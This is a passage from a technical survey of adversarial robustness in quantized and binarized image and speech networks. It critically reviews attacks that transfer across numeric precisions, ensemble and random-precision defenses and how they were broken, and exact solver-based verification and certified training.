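Later methods have adapted Lipschitz control to other kinds of quantization. Farkya and colleagues penalize the distance between neighboring allowed values in their network's feature layer. These values span the range from the smallest to the largest feature, so they spread apart if the network amplifies noise. A stronger penalty improved accuracy under PGD up to a point, but on MNIST the strongest penalty reduced accuracy to chance, apparently because all the features had collapsed to the same value.

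Binary weights need a different approach because a row of 1,440 weights of -1 and +1 has a length of about 38, and changing their signs can't bring it closer to 1. *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network* (2022) argues that the singular values of binary weight matrices are also hard to calculate. Its method estimates each layer's Lipschitz constant from the activations instead of the weights.

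Defensive quantization doesn't address the error from rounding the weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* measured the spectral norm of this error in some layers and concluded that the last few, especially the final one, amplify it most. It also found that adversarially trained networks tolerate weight rounding poorly. Defensive quantization penalizes every layer alike, so its penalty may be too weak in the layers where rounding the weights does the most damage.

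## Attacks crafted at one precision and used at another

An attacker who doesn't have a device's quantized network can craft adversarial examples on a full-precision version and hope they also fool the quantized one. Several studies found that many of these examples fail, and some researchers have built defenses on this effect.

When a transferred example fails to fool the target network, another image within the same perturbation budget may still fool it.

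### How far rounding moves a boundary

Rounding a trained network's weights shifts its decision boundaries, where two classes have equal scores. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) estimates the shift from the gap g between the two highest logits. The distance from an image to the boundary is about |g| / ‖∇g‖. If rounding changes g, the boundary moves by about the size of that change divided by ‖∇g‖. For example, if g is 0.2 and ‖∇g‖ is 4, the boundary is about 0.05 away. If rounding lowers g by 0.3, the boundary moves about 0.075, past the image, and the prediction changes.

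Rounding the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network to 6 bits lowered its accuracy by only 0.29 points but changed 5.3% of its predictions on test images. It changed 24.5% of predictions on images close to a decision boundary. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, 8-bit rounding changed no test predictions, but the boundaries still moved. Kiselev mapped them on a grid laid over a two-dimensional slice of the input space. Of the grid cells that contained a boundary before or after rounding, only 57% contained one both times.

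These figures are for clean images, but the same reasoning applies to adversarial examples. An attack that looks for the smallest change stops just past the boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo the attack. If the boundary is equally likely to move either way, about half of these examples will fail. Examples farther past the boundary are more likely to survive. If rounding changes no logit by more than η, every image on which a wrong class leads the correct one by more than 2η also fools the rounded network. The parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack sets this lead.

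### Transfer between separately trained networks

Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each precision instead of rounding a finished one. They tested adversarial examples from each network on all the others. The table shows the target network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images crafted using BIM with a budget of 0.03. The quantized networks have rounded weights and activations except where marked.

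| Source network | Full precision | 1 bit, weights only | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 89% | 88% | 79% | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Full precision | 7% | 28% | 64% | 32% | 38% | 26% |
| 1 bit, weights only | 20% | 7% | 64% | 27% | 37% | 23% |
| 1 bit | 88% | 88% | 66% | 86% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 bits | 30% | 35% | 68% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| 3 bits | 38% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 11% | 33% |
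| 4 bits | 32% | 40% | 69% | 26% | 42% | 6% |

Bernhard and colleagues call this transfer very poor. It is much weaker than a direct attack but would still be a serious problem for anyone relying on these networks. Excluding the fully binarized network, transferred examples reduced accuracy from almost 90% to between 20% and 46%. For each image, an attacker could also craft examples on several source networks and use whichever example works.

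The experiment lacks a control, a second full-precision network trained from a different random start. Separately trained networks make somewhat different mistakes even at the same precision, as the tests of Mądry's network showed. Without this control, we can't tell from the grid how much of the failure comes from the change in precision.

Judging by the grid, the change in precision may matter little, at least above 1 bit. Examples from the 4-bit network transferred better to the 2-bit network than to the 3-bit one, although 3 bits is closer to 4. Examples from the full-precision network worked about as well on networks with only their weights rounded as on those that also had activations of 2 to 4 bits. The networks with only rounded weights kept 27% to 33% accuracy.

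The fully binarized network is an exception, both as a target and as a source. As a target, it kept 58% accuracy on FGSM examples from the full-precision network and 66% under FGSM using its own gradients. On SVHN, the figures were 63% and 78%. The lower accuracy on transferred examples is another sign of the gradient masking described earlier. Gupta and Ajanthan found the same pattern in their binarized networks, so poor transfer from full precision is not a general rule.

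Adversarial examples crafted on the binarized network are of little use against other networks. The BIM examples mostly failed on the binarized network itself and, as expected, also failed elsewhere. SPSA is a fairer test because its examples reduced the binarized network's accuracy to 16%. The full-precision network still had 81% accuracy on those examples.

### Two explanations for the failures

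Bernhard and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which they call the quantization shift phenomenon, is that rounding can map the clean and attacked values to the same number. As with pixels, this removes the attack's effect only if no rounding threshold lies between the two values.

Rounding can also hinder transfer in the other direction, from a quantized network to a full-precision one. With 2-bit activations between 0 and 1, an attack may rely on raising an activation from 0.49 to 0.51, which rounding turns into a jump of 1/3. In a full-precision network, that activation changes by only 0.02. Rounded activations don't seem to be the main obstacle, however, because examples did not transfer much better to networks that round only their weights. Rounding the weights can also cancel an attack, as a small example in the paper shows.

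The second explanation is that the networks' gradients point in different directions. Bernhard and colleagues compared the gradients a and b of two networks using the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( ‖a‖ ‖b‖ )

which is 1 for gradients that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The values were fairly close to 0, and they were lowest for pairs that included the fully binarized network. SPSA examples also transferred poorly, so errors in the straight-through estimator can't be the only reason.

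This explanation fits the results for the binarized network better, but an almost perpendicular gradient can still help an attacker. With a similarity of 0.1, a small step along the source's gradient raises the target's loss a tenth as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.1 is far better than guessing. The networks were also trained separately, so their gradients might differ even without rounding.

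### Higher-confidence examples

Attackers can try to improve transfer by making the source network more confident in the wrong class. Bernhard and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with values of κ from 5 to 25 and reported the best result for each source. These are the results for examples from the full-precision network, tested on the networks with 2-bit to 4-bit weights and activations:

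| Images | Attack | Accuracy | Average largest pixel change | Average Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 26–38% | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner, κ ≥ 5 | 32–41% | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| SVHN | BIM | 53–55% | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| SVHN | Carlini and Wagner, κ ≥ 5 | 23–27% | 0.11 | 0.9 |

The high-confidence examples transferred much better than BIM's on SVHN but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. They also changed some pixels by two to four times BIM's budget, although their total Euclidean change was smaller. The paper gives no transfer results for κ = 0, so the benefit of extra confidence alone is unclear. But it didn't solve the problem of the fully binarized source. With that source, the attack produced changes large enough for people to notice, and the full-precision network still had 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

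### Five precisions that must agree

If an adversarial example fools a network at one precision but not at another, a defender can run the network at several precisions and compare the predictions. Bernhard and colleagues combined the full-precision network with the four networks whose weights and activations are both rounded. Their system rejects an image unless at least four of the five networks agree on its class for CIFAR-10, or all five for SVHN.

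Even without an attack, the system correctly classifies fewer images than the full-precision network alone. It gave an answer for 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images and got 90% of those right, which is about 78% of all images. The full-precision network classified 89% correctly.

In the tests, the attacker crafted examples on only one of the five networks. BIM examples from the full-precision network fooled the system 56% of the time on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the system rejected or correctly classified more than 80% of them. Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows its details, and they didn't attack all five networks together. Nothing in the system is random, so that attacker wouldn't need to average over random choices. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could also ignore the fully binarized network, which is the hardest to fool, because four of the five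 votes are enough.

### EMPIR and its defeat

Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran (2020), in *EMPIR*, proposed a smaller ensemble of one full-precision network, which should keep clean accuracy high, and two low-precision networks, which should add robustness. The three start from different random weights and decide by majority vote. The low-precision networks use at most 4 bits, so the ensemble needs less than 25% more memory and computation than the full-precision network alone.

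On CIFAR-10, Sen and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.1, about three times the usual one, for every attack except Carlini and Wagner's, which has no budget.

| Attack | Full precision | EMPIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 50 iterations | 13.4% | 48.5% |
| FGSM | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| BIM, 40 steps | 12.0% | 24.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 10.7% | 13.6% |

The paper reports an average gain of 15.2 points across four attacks. But an attacker would choose the attack that works best, and the gain under PGD was only 2.9 points. More than half of the average comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack, where survival means only that a short search failed to find an adversarial example. The attacks also seem weak in general, because the undefended network kept at least 10% accuracy under all four at a budget of 0.1, when it should have had almost none left.

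The attacker had full access to all three networks and used approximate gradients for the rounding. At each step, the attack averaged the gradients of only the networks that voted for the winning class, so the set could change between steps. Once a network was fooled, it dropped out of the average, and later steps might undo the progress made against it.

Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler loss. They averaged the class probabilities of all three networks,

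p(x) = ( p₁(x) + p₂(x) + p₃(x) ) / 3

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of this average. With a perturbation budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original one, EMPIR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.5%.

They point out that this loss doesn't quite match the vote. If two networks give the correct class a probability of 55% and the third gives it 0%, the average is 37%. If one wrong class had the remaining 63%, averaging would pick that class, but the vote would still be two to one for the correct one. They had planned to look for a better loss if this one failed, but they didn't need to. Because they also ran the attack for more steps, it's unclear how much the new loss contributed to the result.

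Tramèr and colleagues also broke two ensembles of full-precision networks, reducing one to 0% accuracy and the other to less than 5%. Mixing precisions therefore doesn't seem to have given EMPIR any special protection.

### Switching precision at random

EMPIR always runs the same three networks. A defender can instead store one network and choose its precision at random for each image, so the attacker doesn't know which version will process the image. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that attacks transfer poorly between different precisions of a single adversarially trained network, and bases a defense on this. Separate training can't explain the poor transfer, because the versions share their weights.

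*2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) develops this into a system called Random Precision Switch and a chip design that runs it efficiently. Each training step picks a random precision, rounds the network to it, crafts adversarial examples against that version and updates the shared weights. The network has separate batch-normalization statistics for each precision. At run time, the system picks a precision from 4 to 16 bits for each input and rounds both weights and activations to it.

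In most of Fu and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew the weights and the set of precisions but crafted each example for one precision chosen at random. With 13 precisions, the attacker's choice matches the defender's only about 8% of the time. They also designed an adaptive attack, E-PGD, which runs PGD on the average output of all the precisions. E-PGD applies the idea that defeated EMPIR to versions of a single network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 variant, with a budget of 8.

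| Attack | Precisions the attacker used | Adversarial training, full precision | With random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | One at random | 51.2% | 65.2% |
| E-PGD, 20 steps | All, averaged | 51.2% | 60.1% |
| AutoAttack | One at random | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| Bandits | One at random | 59.8% | 71.8% |

Averaging over the precisions reduced the gain from 14 points to 9. Running E-PGD for 100 steps made almost no further difference. On CIFAR-100, averaging cut the gain from 13.8 points to 9.6.

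AutoAttack is stronger than E-PGD in the same table, leaving only 54.6% accuracy even though it targeted a single precision. Fu and colleagues don't report a version of AutoAttack that averages over all precisions. If averaging strengthened it by the same 5 points as PGD, accuracy would fall to about 49.5%, only 2 points above the network without switching. This is a rough guess, but the defense's main benefit could largely disappear under an attack that no one appears to have run.

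The paper cites its result for Bandits, an attack that doesn't use gradients, as evidence that gradients aren't obfuscated. But raising the attack's perturbation budget from 8 to 12 lowered accuracy by 14 points without precision switching and by only 1 point with it. An attack that gains so little from a larger budget is probably not working properly.

The cause of the poor transfer is also unclear. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference in rounding noise between two precisions protects the network from the perturbation. They found poor transfer regardless of how far apart the precisions were. But at 12 bits, rounding shifts a number inside the quantizer's range by at most about 0.01% of that range, while the attacker can shift a pixel by 3%, so 12-bit and 16-bit versions of the same network should make almost identical mistakes. Even at 6 bits, rounding changed only 5.3% of the predictions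 in Kiselev's CIFAR-10 network.

Attacks transferred poorly between precisions even before the versions had separate batch-normalization statistics. Those statistics could make the versions differ in more than rounding, and training with them widened the gaps, especially at higher precisions. Comparing the outputs of the 12-bit and 16-bit versions on the same images would help explain the poor transfer.

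### Random rounding and ensemble training

Farkya and colleagues keep the number of bits fixed and randomize the rounding instead. Their network rounds its input and features to 16 levels. A value can land on any level up to α steps away, with nearer levels more likely. Their best CIFAR-10 network uses α = 16, so a value can land on any level. During training, the network classifies 16 randomly rounded copies of each image, with a penalty for producing similar features across copies. An attack that fools one copy should then be less likely to fool the others.

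The attacker knew the whole defense, including the random quantizer, and could compute gradients through it using the smooth approximation used in training. Under PGD with 16 draws and a budget of 0.02, the defended network had the 53.1% accuracy reported earlier, compared with 7.8% for an ordinary network.

Most of this gain comes from adding noise to the input. A version that randomly rounded only the input, without random features or the diversity penalty, kept 49.0%. The ensemble training therefore added about 4 points.

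More draws, or BPDA with the identity instead of the smooth approximation, might lower the 53.1% further. Accuracy was 24.8% at the largest budget, but the paper gives that budget as 0.1 in its table and as 10/255 (0.039) in its text.

Farkya and colleagues also compare their method with EMPIR under PGD at a budget of 0.1, reporting 21.8% for their method and 10.7% for EMPIR. In Sen and colleagues' table, however, 10.7% is the result for the undefended network, and EMPIR's result is 13.6%. Neither figure from that table reflects the stronger attack that broke EMPIR.

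### Whether the attacker can obtain the deployed version

Low transfer protects a network only while the attacker can't obtain or imitate the version that the device runs. A fixed precision is a poor secret. There are few common choices, and Bernhard and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to guess the quantization from the device's memory and hardware. The attacker can then round a public network in the same way. If several precisions remain plausible, they can look for one perturbation r that works on all of them by maximizing the average loss

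(1/|B|) · Σ L( f_b(x + r), y )

where B is the set of plausible precisions, |B| is their number, f_b is the network at precision b, and the sum runs over B.

An attacker who can send images to the device and read its class scores doesn't need to know the precision. SPSA defeated the 2-bit to 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks this way. The attacker can also use the device's answers to train a substitute network, as in the attacks on MNIST networks and thermometer encoding described earlier.

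With random switching, an attacker who knows the set of precisions still doesn't know which one the device will use next. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can keep trying until the device picks a precision at which the attack works. An image that fools the network at 4 of 13 precisions has a 31% chance of success on one try and an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A fair test of a switching defense should therefore use examples optimized over all the precisions and measure how often they succeed both on a single try and within several.

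The idea has recently spread to speech recognition. Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, choose a random precision for each prediction and report significantly better robustness across several models and attacks. They also compare the outputs at different precisions to detect adversarial recordings.

An attack on an earlier speech defense shows how an attacker might respond. The defense compared the transcript of a whole recording with the transcript of its beginning, and chose the length of that beginning at random. Tramèr and colleagues optimized their attack for three fixed lengths at once, and the resulting recordings also worked for the lengths in between, fooling both the recognizer and the detector every time. The largest change to the sound wave rose from a median of 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 values.

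## Exact verification and adversarial training of quantized networks

Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, but an exact verifier can determine whether an image has an adversarial example. It translates the network and the perturbation budget into constraints, adds the condition that a wrong class gets the highest score, and runs a solver on them. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. Gradient masking can't affect the result, because the solver doesn't use gradients.

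### A two-neuron example

Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, whose values are whole numbers. A binarized network has two neurons with weights of -1 and +1:

h₁ = +1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 10, otherwise −1

h₂ = +1 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise −1

Class A's score is h₁ + h₂, class B's is −(h₁ + h₂), and ties go to A. The network therefore outputs B only if both neurons output −1. For the clean image (7, 6), both neurons output +1, so the network correctly classifies it as A.

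An adversarial example must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 9 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1. Adding the two inequalities gives 2x₁ ≤ 8, so x₁ can be at most 4. With a budget of 2, x₁ can't go below 5, which proves that no adversarial example exists. With a budget of 3, x₁ can be 4, and the inequalities then require x₂ to be 5, so only one of the 49 permitted images fools the network.

FGSM with straight-through gradients fails on this image. Lowering x₁ pushes both neurons toward −1, but changing x₂ pushes them in opposite directions, so the gradient for x₂ is zero. The attack ends at (4, 6), where the sum is still 10 and the network still outputs A. PGD fails in the same way if it starts from the clean image.

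A satisfiability (SAT) solver works with true-or-false variables, so the constraints must be written in a different form. With a budget of 3, x₁ is 4 plus the number of true variables among t₁ to t₆, and x₂ is 3 plus the number among u₁ to u₆. The first neuron outputs +1 if at least 3 of these 12 variables are true. The second outputs +1 if at least 5 of the 12 statements "t₁" to "t₆" and "not u₁" to "not u₆" are true. Neurons in later layers can be written the same way because their inputs already have only two values. Learned thresholds are usually fractions, but a threshold of 9.4 can be rounded up to 10 without changing the neuron's output, because the sum is always a whole number.

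### An integer-programming attack

*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, by Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, describes each neuron with inequalities instead. For the first neuron above, let a = x₁ + x₂ − 9.5. With a budget of 3, a lies between L = −2.5 and U = 9.5. A variable h, which must be 0 or 1, then has to satisfy

a ≤ U · h and a ≥ L · (1 − h)

h must be 1 if a is positive and 0 if a is negative. The solver searches for the perturbation that gives a chosen wrong class the largest lead over the original prediction.

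On small networks, where the solver could finish, the best possible attack did better than an iterated version of FGSM. But the solver soon became too slow as networks and budgets grew. With a budget of 0.01 on MNIST, it averaged 27 seconds per image for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds with 200 neurons per layer. At larger budgets, most runs reached the 30-minute limit.

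Khalil and colleagues therefore designed a faster attack, IProp, which solves a small integer program for each layer. It finds outputs of the last hidden layer that would favor the wrong class, picks a few neurons to change, and searches backward for signals in each earlier layer that would produce those changes. IProp beat iterated FGSM on nearly all the networks and budgets they tried. Gupta and Ajanthan's temperature-scaled PGD later beat IProp, so vanishing gradients may explain much of IProp's lead over FGSM. IProp can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist, as *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) points out.

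### Proofs for binarized networks

In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) translated a whole binarized network into a SAT formula. The network had four hidden layers of 100 to 200 neurons and rounded its input images to black and white. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With a perturbation budget of 1 and a five-minute limit per image, the SAT solver determined whether an adversarial example existed for 180 of 200 MNIST images, compared with 130 for integer programming.

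Deciding an image means either proving the network robust on it or finding an adversarial example, so these counts don't measure robustness. Narodytska and colleagues report the number of proofs only for digits with photographs in the background. At a budget of 1, their best method decided 191 of 200 images and proved the network robust on 138 of them. At a budget of 5, it decided 116 and proved robustness for only 4. It found adversarial examples for the other 112 and left 84 undecided, so the network was robust on somewhere between 2% and 44% of the images.

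Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, removed most of this uncertainty by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver handles "at least k of n" constraints directly instead of splitting them into many small clauses, which makes it more than a hundred times faster. They also train networks to have many zero weights, spread evenly across the layers. Compared with ordinary ternary weights, their method raised the share of zero weights in the first layer of an MNIST network from 16% to 91% and cut the average verification time per image from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

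This made it possible to compare PGD with the exact answer for every test image. The table shows results for a binarized convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient rule | 35.42% | 22.79% | 11.13% |
| Gradient of tanh | 38.79% | 24.98% | 14.70% |
| Gradient of tanh, adjusted during training | 35.17% | 24.69% | 20.08% |
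| Same, plus examples found by the solver | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

With the standard rule, which blocks the gradient wherever a neuron's input is outside −1 to 1, PGD overstated robustness by a factor of two, since about half of the images that survived it had an adversarial example within the budget. As with thermometer encoding, the network had trained on examples from the same weak attack.

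Jia and Rinard replaced the rule with the derivative 1 − tanh²(αr), where r is the neuron's input. At the start of each pass through the training data, they chose the α that made PGD most successful. This raised true robustness by 9 points but changed accuracy under PGD by only 2, so an evaluation that used only PGD would have missed most of the improvement.

### Binarized and full-precision networks compared

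Jia and Rinard also compare their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who verified full-precision networks of the same two designs. The full-precision solver sometimes ran out of time and left images undecided. The upper end of each range in the table counts these images as robust.

| Images and budget | Design | Clean, binarized | Clean, full precision | Robust, binarized | Robust, full precision |
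|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 97.4% | 98.7% | 89.3% | 94.3–94.4% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 97.5% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 94.3% | 97.3% | 66.4% | 80.7–81.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 96.4% | 97.5% | 77.6% | 59.6–83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.6% | 61.1% | 26.1% | 45.9–47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 47.4% | 61.4% | 30.5% | 41.4–51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 37.8% | 40.5% | 18.9% | 20.3–22.7% |
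| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 35.0% | 42.8% | 22.6% | 19.8–25.2% |

The binarized network is less robust in six of the eight rows. In the other two, its result falls within the range for full precision. Jia and Rinard call the results comparable in most cases, which seems generous for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the binarized networks are at least 11 points behind. The two groups trained their networks differently, so binarization may not explain the whole gap. But the table doesn't support the claim that binarized networks are more robust.

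Binarization makes robustness much easier to prove. Verifying the large CIFAR-10 design at 8/255 took 0.18 seconds per image for the binarized network and 422 seconds for the full-precision one.

Proofs about binarized networks are also more reliable, because these networks mostly add whole numbers and the solver can reproduce their calculations exactly. Verifiers for full-precision networks usually assume exact arithmetic, but real hardware makes small rounding errors. In separate work, Jia and Rinard exploited these errors to construct adversarial examples for a network that a verifier had declared robust. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) is about the difficulties of verifying deployed networks.

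The solver can also test a system that rejects an image when its networks disagree, like the mixed-precision ensemble in the previous section. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, an attacker could fool the large binarized network on 22.4% of images. Requiring the small network to agree reduced this to 17.2%, but lowered clean accuracy from 96.4% to 93.3%. Because the solver searched for images that fool both networks at once, no adaptive attack within the same budget can exceed 17.2%.

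### Networks with several bits

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) verified networks with 6 to 10 bits. Their solver uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), an extension of SAT that handles a chip's integer operations directly. They trained one MNIST network of 890 neurons, without adversarial training, and then rounded it to each precision. Each pixel could change by at most 1 or 2 brightness levels out of 255. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished.

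| Precision | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4% | 69.7% | 18 minutes |
| 7 bits | 91.8% | 86.5% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 bits | 92.2% | 88.9% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 bits | 94.3% | 91.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 bits | 95.5% | 91.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |
| Full precision | 94.7% | 91.4% | – |

The gap between clean accuracy and robustness is 3 to 5 points at every precision, so coarser rounding mainly made the network worse at recognizing digits. However, the perturbation budget is tiny, and the results could differ at the larger budgets that most attack papers use.

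Adding bits doesn't always improve robustness for individual images. Some images were safe at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. This happens because rounding can move a value up or down. The number 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one bit after the binary point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If the network's decision depends on whether this value exceeds 0.3, the two-bit version gives a different answer from the others. Giacobbe and colleagues construct a small network that is robust with one or three such bits but vulnerable with two. Overall robustness across the MNIST images, however, never fell as precision rose.

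A proof for the full-precision network doesn't carry over to its quantized version. The full-precision verdict was wrong for the quantized network on 28% of images at 6 bits and 0.8% at 10 bits. The 6-bit errors arose mostly because the quantized network misclassified many clean images.

Iterated FGSM found every vulnerable image at 10 bits, but at 7 bits it missed some, amounting to 1.6% of all images. Only 5.3% of all images were both correctly classified and vulnerable at 7 bits, so the attack apparently missed about 30% of them (4 of 13).

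Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, made the SMT method much faster. Before running the solver, they calculate the range of values that each neuron can take within the budget. If a neuron's input can't reach the limits where the network clamps it, the solver doesn't need to consider clamping for that neuron. The method solved 318 cases on MNIST with these simplifications and 88 without them.

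The new method was tested on a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 weights and biases. Its median time per image was 5 seconds, compared with 47 minutes for the earlier method using the same SAT solver. At a perturbation budget of 4, the new method could decide robustness for 56% of images and the earlier one for 1%.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, while the same problem for idealized full-precision networks is NP-complete. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and computer scientists generally believe they are harder. But the proof allows more complicated conditions on the outputs than that the correct class scores highest, so checking robustness alone may be easier.

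### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on binarized networks improves the solvers and makes their answers easier to check. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* presents a method that works forward through the network one layer at a time and is best at proving that an image is safe. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) builds the constraints of binarized networks into a SAT solver. When this solver reports that no adversarial example exists, it also produces a proof that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the solver's code. The method can also compute quantities such as the number of inputs that violate a condition.

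*Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) rewrites the verification problem for Ising machines and quantum annealers, which search for the lowest-energy state of a system of two-valued variables. Its tests use a ten-class MNIST network and include simulated annealing, a random search on an ordinary computer. Such a search can find an adversarial example, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware for the same task.

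For networks with more bits, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) studies rounding errors using zonotopes, geometric shapes that can represent how neurons' values depend on each other. Separate ranges for each neuron lose this information. In the two-neuron example with a budget of 2, x₁ + x₂ can be as low as 9 and x₁ − x₂ as low as −3, so each neuron can output −1. They can't both do so at once, but the separate ranges don't show this.

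### Quantizing after adversarial training

Adversarial training can lose its benefit when developers quantize the network afterward. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks before and after rounding their weights to 3 bits:

| Images | Training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3 bits | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3 bits |
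|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 98.97% | 4.38% | 2.63% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40% | 42.69% | 97.77% | 33.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.00% | 47.92% | 2.20% | 11.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.27% | 19.84% | 66.80% | 17.90% |

Most of the lost robustness comes from lost accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, the rounded network classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly, but it still resisted PGD on 79% of those. The loss of robustness also depends on how developers choose the precision. The layer-by-layer method of Song and colleagues, described earlier, used 2 to 4 bits and kept nearly all of an adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD.

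Training with rounding and adversarial examples together should help, because the weights can adapt to both, and it can clearly produce some robustness even at 1 bit. With adversarial training, both defensive quantization and Gupta and Ajanthan's networks with binary weights resisted PGD on a substantial share of images, and Jia and Rinard proved their figure of 22.55%. These results contradict *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks*, which reports that the combination did even worse than adversarial training alone but gives no figures.

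The method that *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* recommends instead is much less robust than its best PGD result suggests. It retrains an ordinary network to move its decision boundaries away from the images. On CIFAR-10, the retrained 3-bit network had 90.14% clean accuracy but only 5.9% accuracy under PGD. Applying a nonlinear function to the weights of the last few layers raised accuracy under PGD to 86.9%. However, the paper itself describes this step as gradient masking, and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was only 23.1%.

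### Training for a guarantee

Certified training tries to make a network's robustness easy to prove. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, adapt a method that computes ranges instead of single values. Each training image becomes a range for every pixel, and each layer turns its input ranges into output ranges, including the rounding. The network is certainly robust on an image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The training loss adds up the violations of this condition:

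loss = Σ max( 0, highest score of wrong class i − lowest score of correct class )

The straight-through estimator carries the gradient through the rounding. If it is inaccurate, the network may train poorly, but the ranges remain valid.

After training, a verifier computes the ranges for each test image. If they are too wide to prove robustness, it runs PGD to look for an adversarial example. If PGD finds none, the verifier splits the range of one pixel in two and repeats the process on each part. In the two-neuron example with a budget of 2, splitting x₂ into 4–5 and 6–8 is enough. In the lower part, x₁ − x₂ is never negative, and in the upper part, x₁ + x₂ is never below 11. Given enough time, the process will reach an answer, because an image has only finitely many permitted versions.

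With 8-bit weights and activations and 20 seconds per image, Lechner and colleagues obtained these results:

| Images | Clean accuracy | Proved robust, budget 1 | Proved robust, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (photos of clothing) | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 4, the verifier left 18.5% of images undecided, so true robustness lies between 59.8% and 78.3%. Splitting ranges lowered the undecided share only from 19.2% to 18.5%, so nearly all of the gain comes from training.

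Lechner and colleagues also report large improvements over the two SMT methods, but the results aren't directly comparable. Nearly all the figures they give for the earlier methods match the number of images those solvers could prove either robust or vulnerable, on a smaller network not trained for robustness.

The method did not work well on CIFAR-10. With one setting of the penalty on large weights, the network had 83.1% clean accuracy but no provable robustness. With another, it was provably robust on 22.4% of images at a perturbation budget of 4, but its clean accuracy was only 30.0%. Using larger networks did not improve these results.

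Lechner and colleagues trace the failure to quantization itself. A quantized activation has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and during training the computed ranges often become wide enough to reach both, even when the actual activations don't. The gradient is zero at the limits, so the network stops learning from those ranges. They suggest letting the quantizer's limits adapt to the computed ranges instead of the activations, but do not test this.

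## Robustness claims for edge devices and language models

Some researchers claim that the 4-bit and 8-bit formats used in practice also add robustness, for image networks on small devices and for language models.

### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested three image networks small enough for microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers in sensors and appliances. One classified CIFAR-10 images, one detected whether a photograph contained a person, and one recognized diseases of coffee plants. After training, they rounded the weights and activations to 16 or 8 bits, which lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

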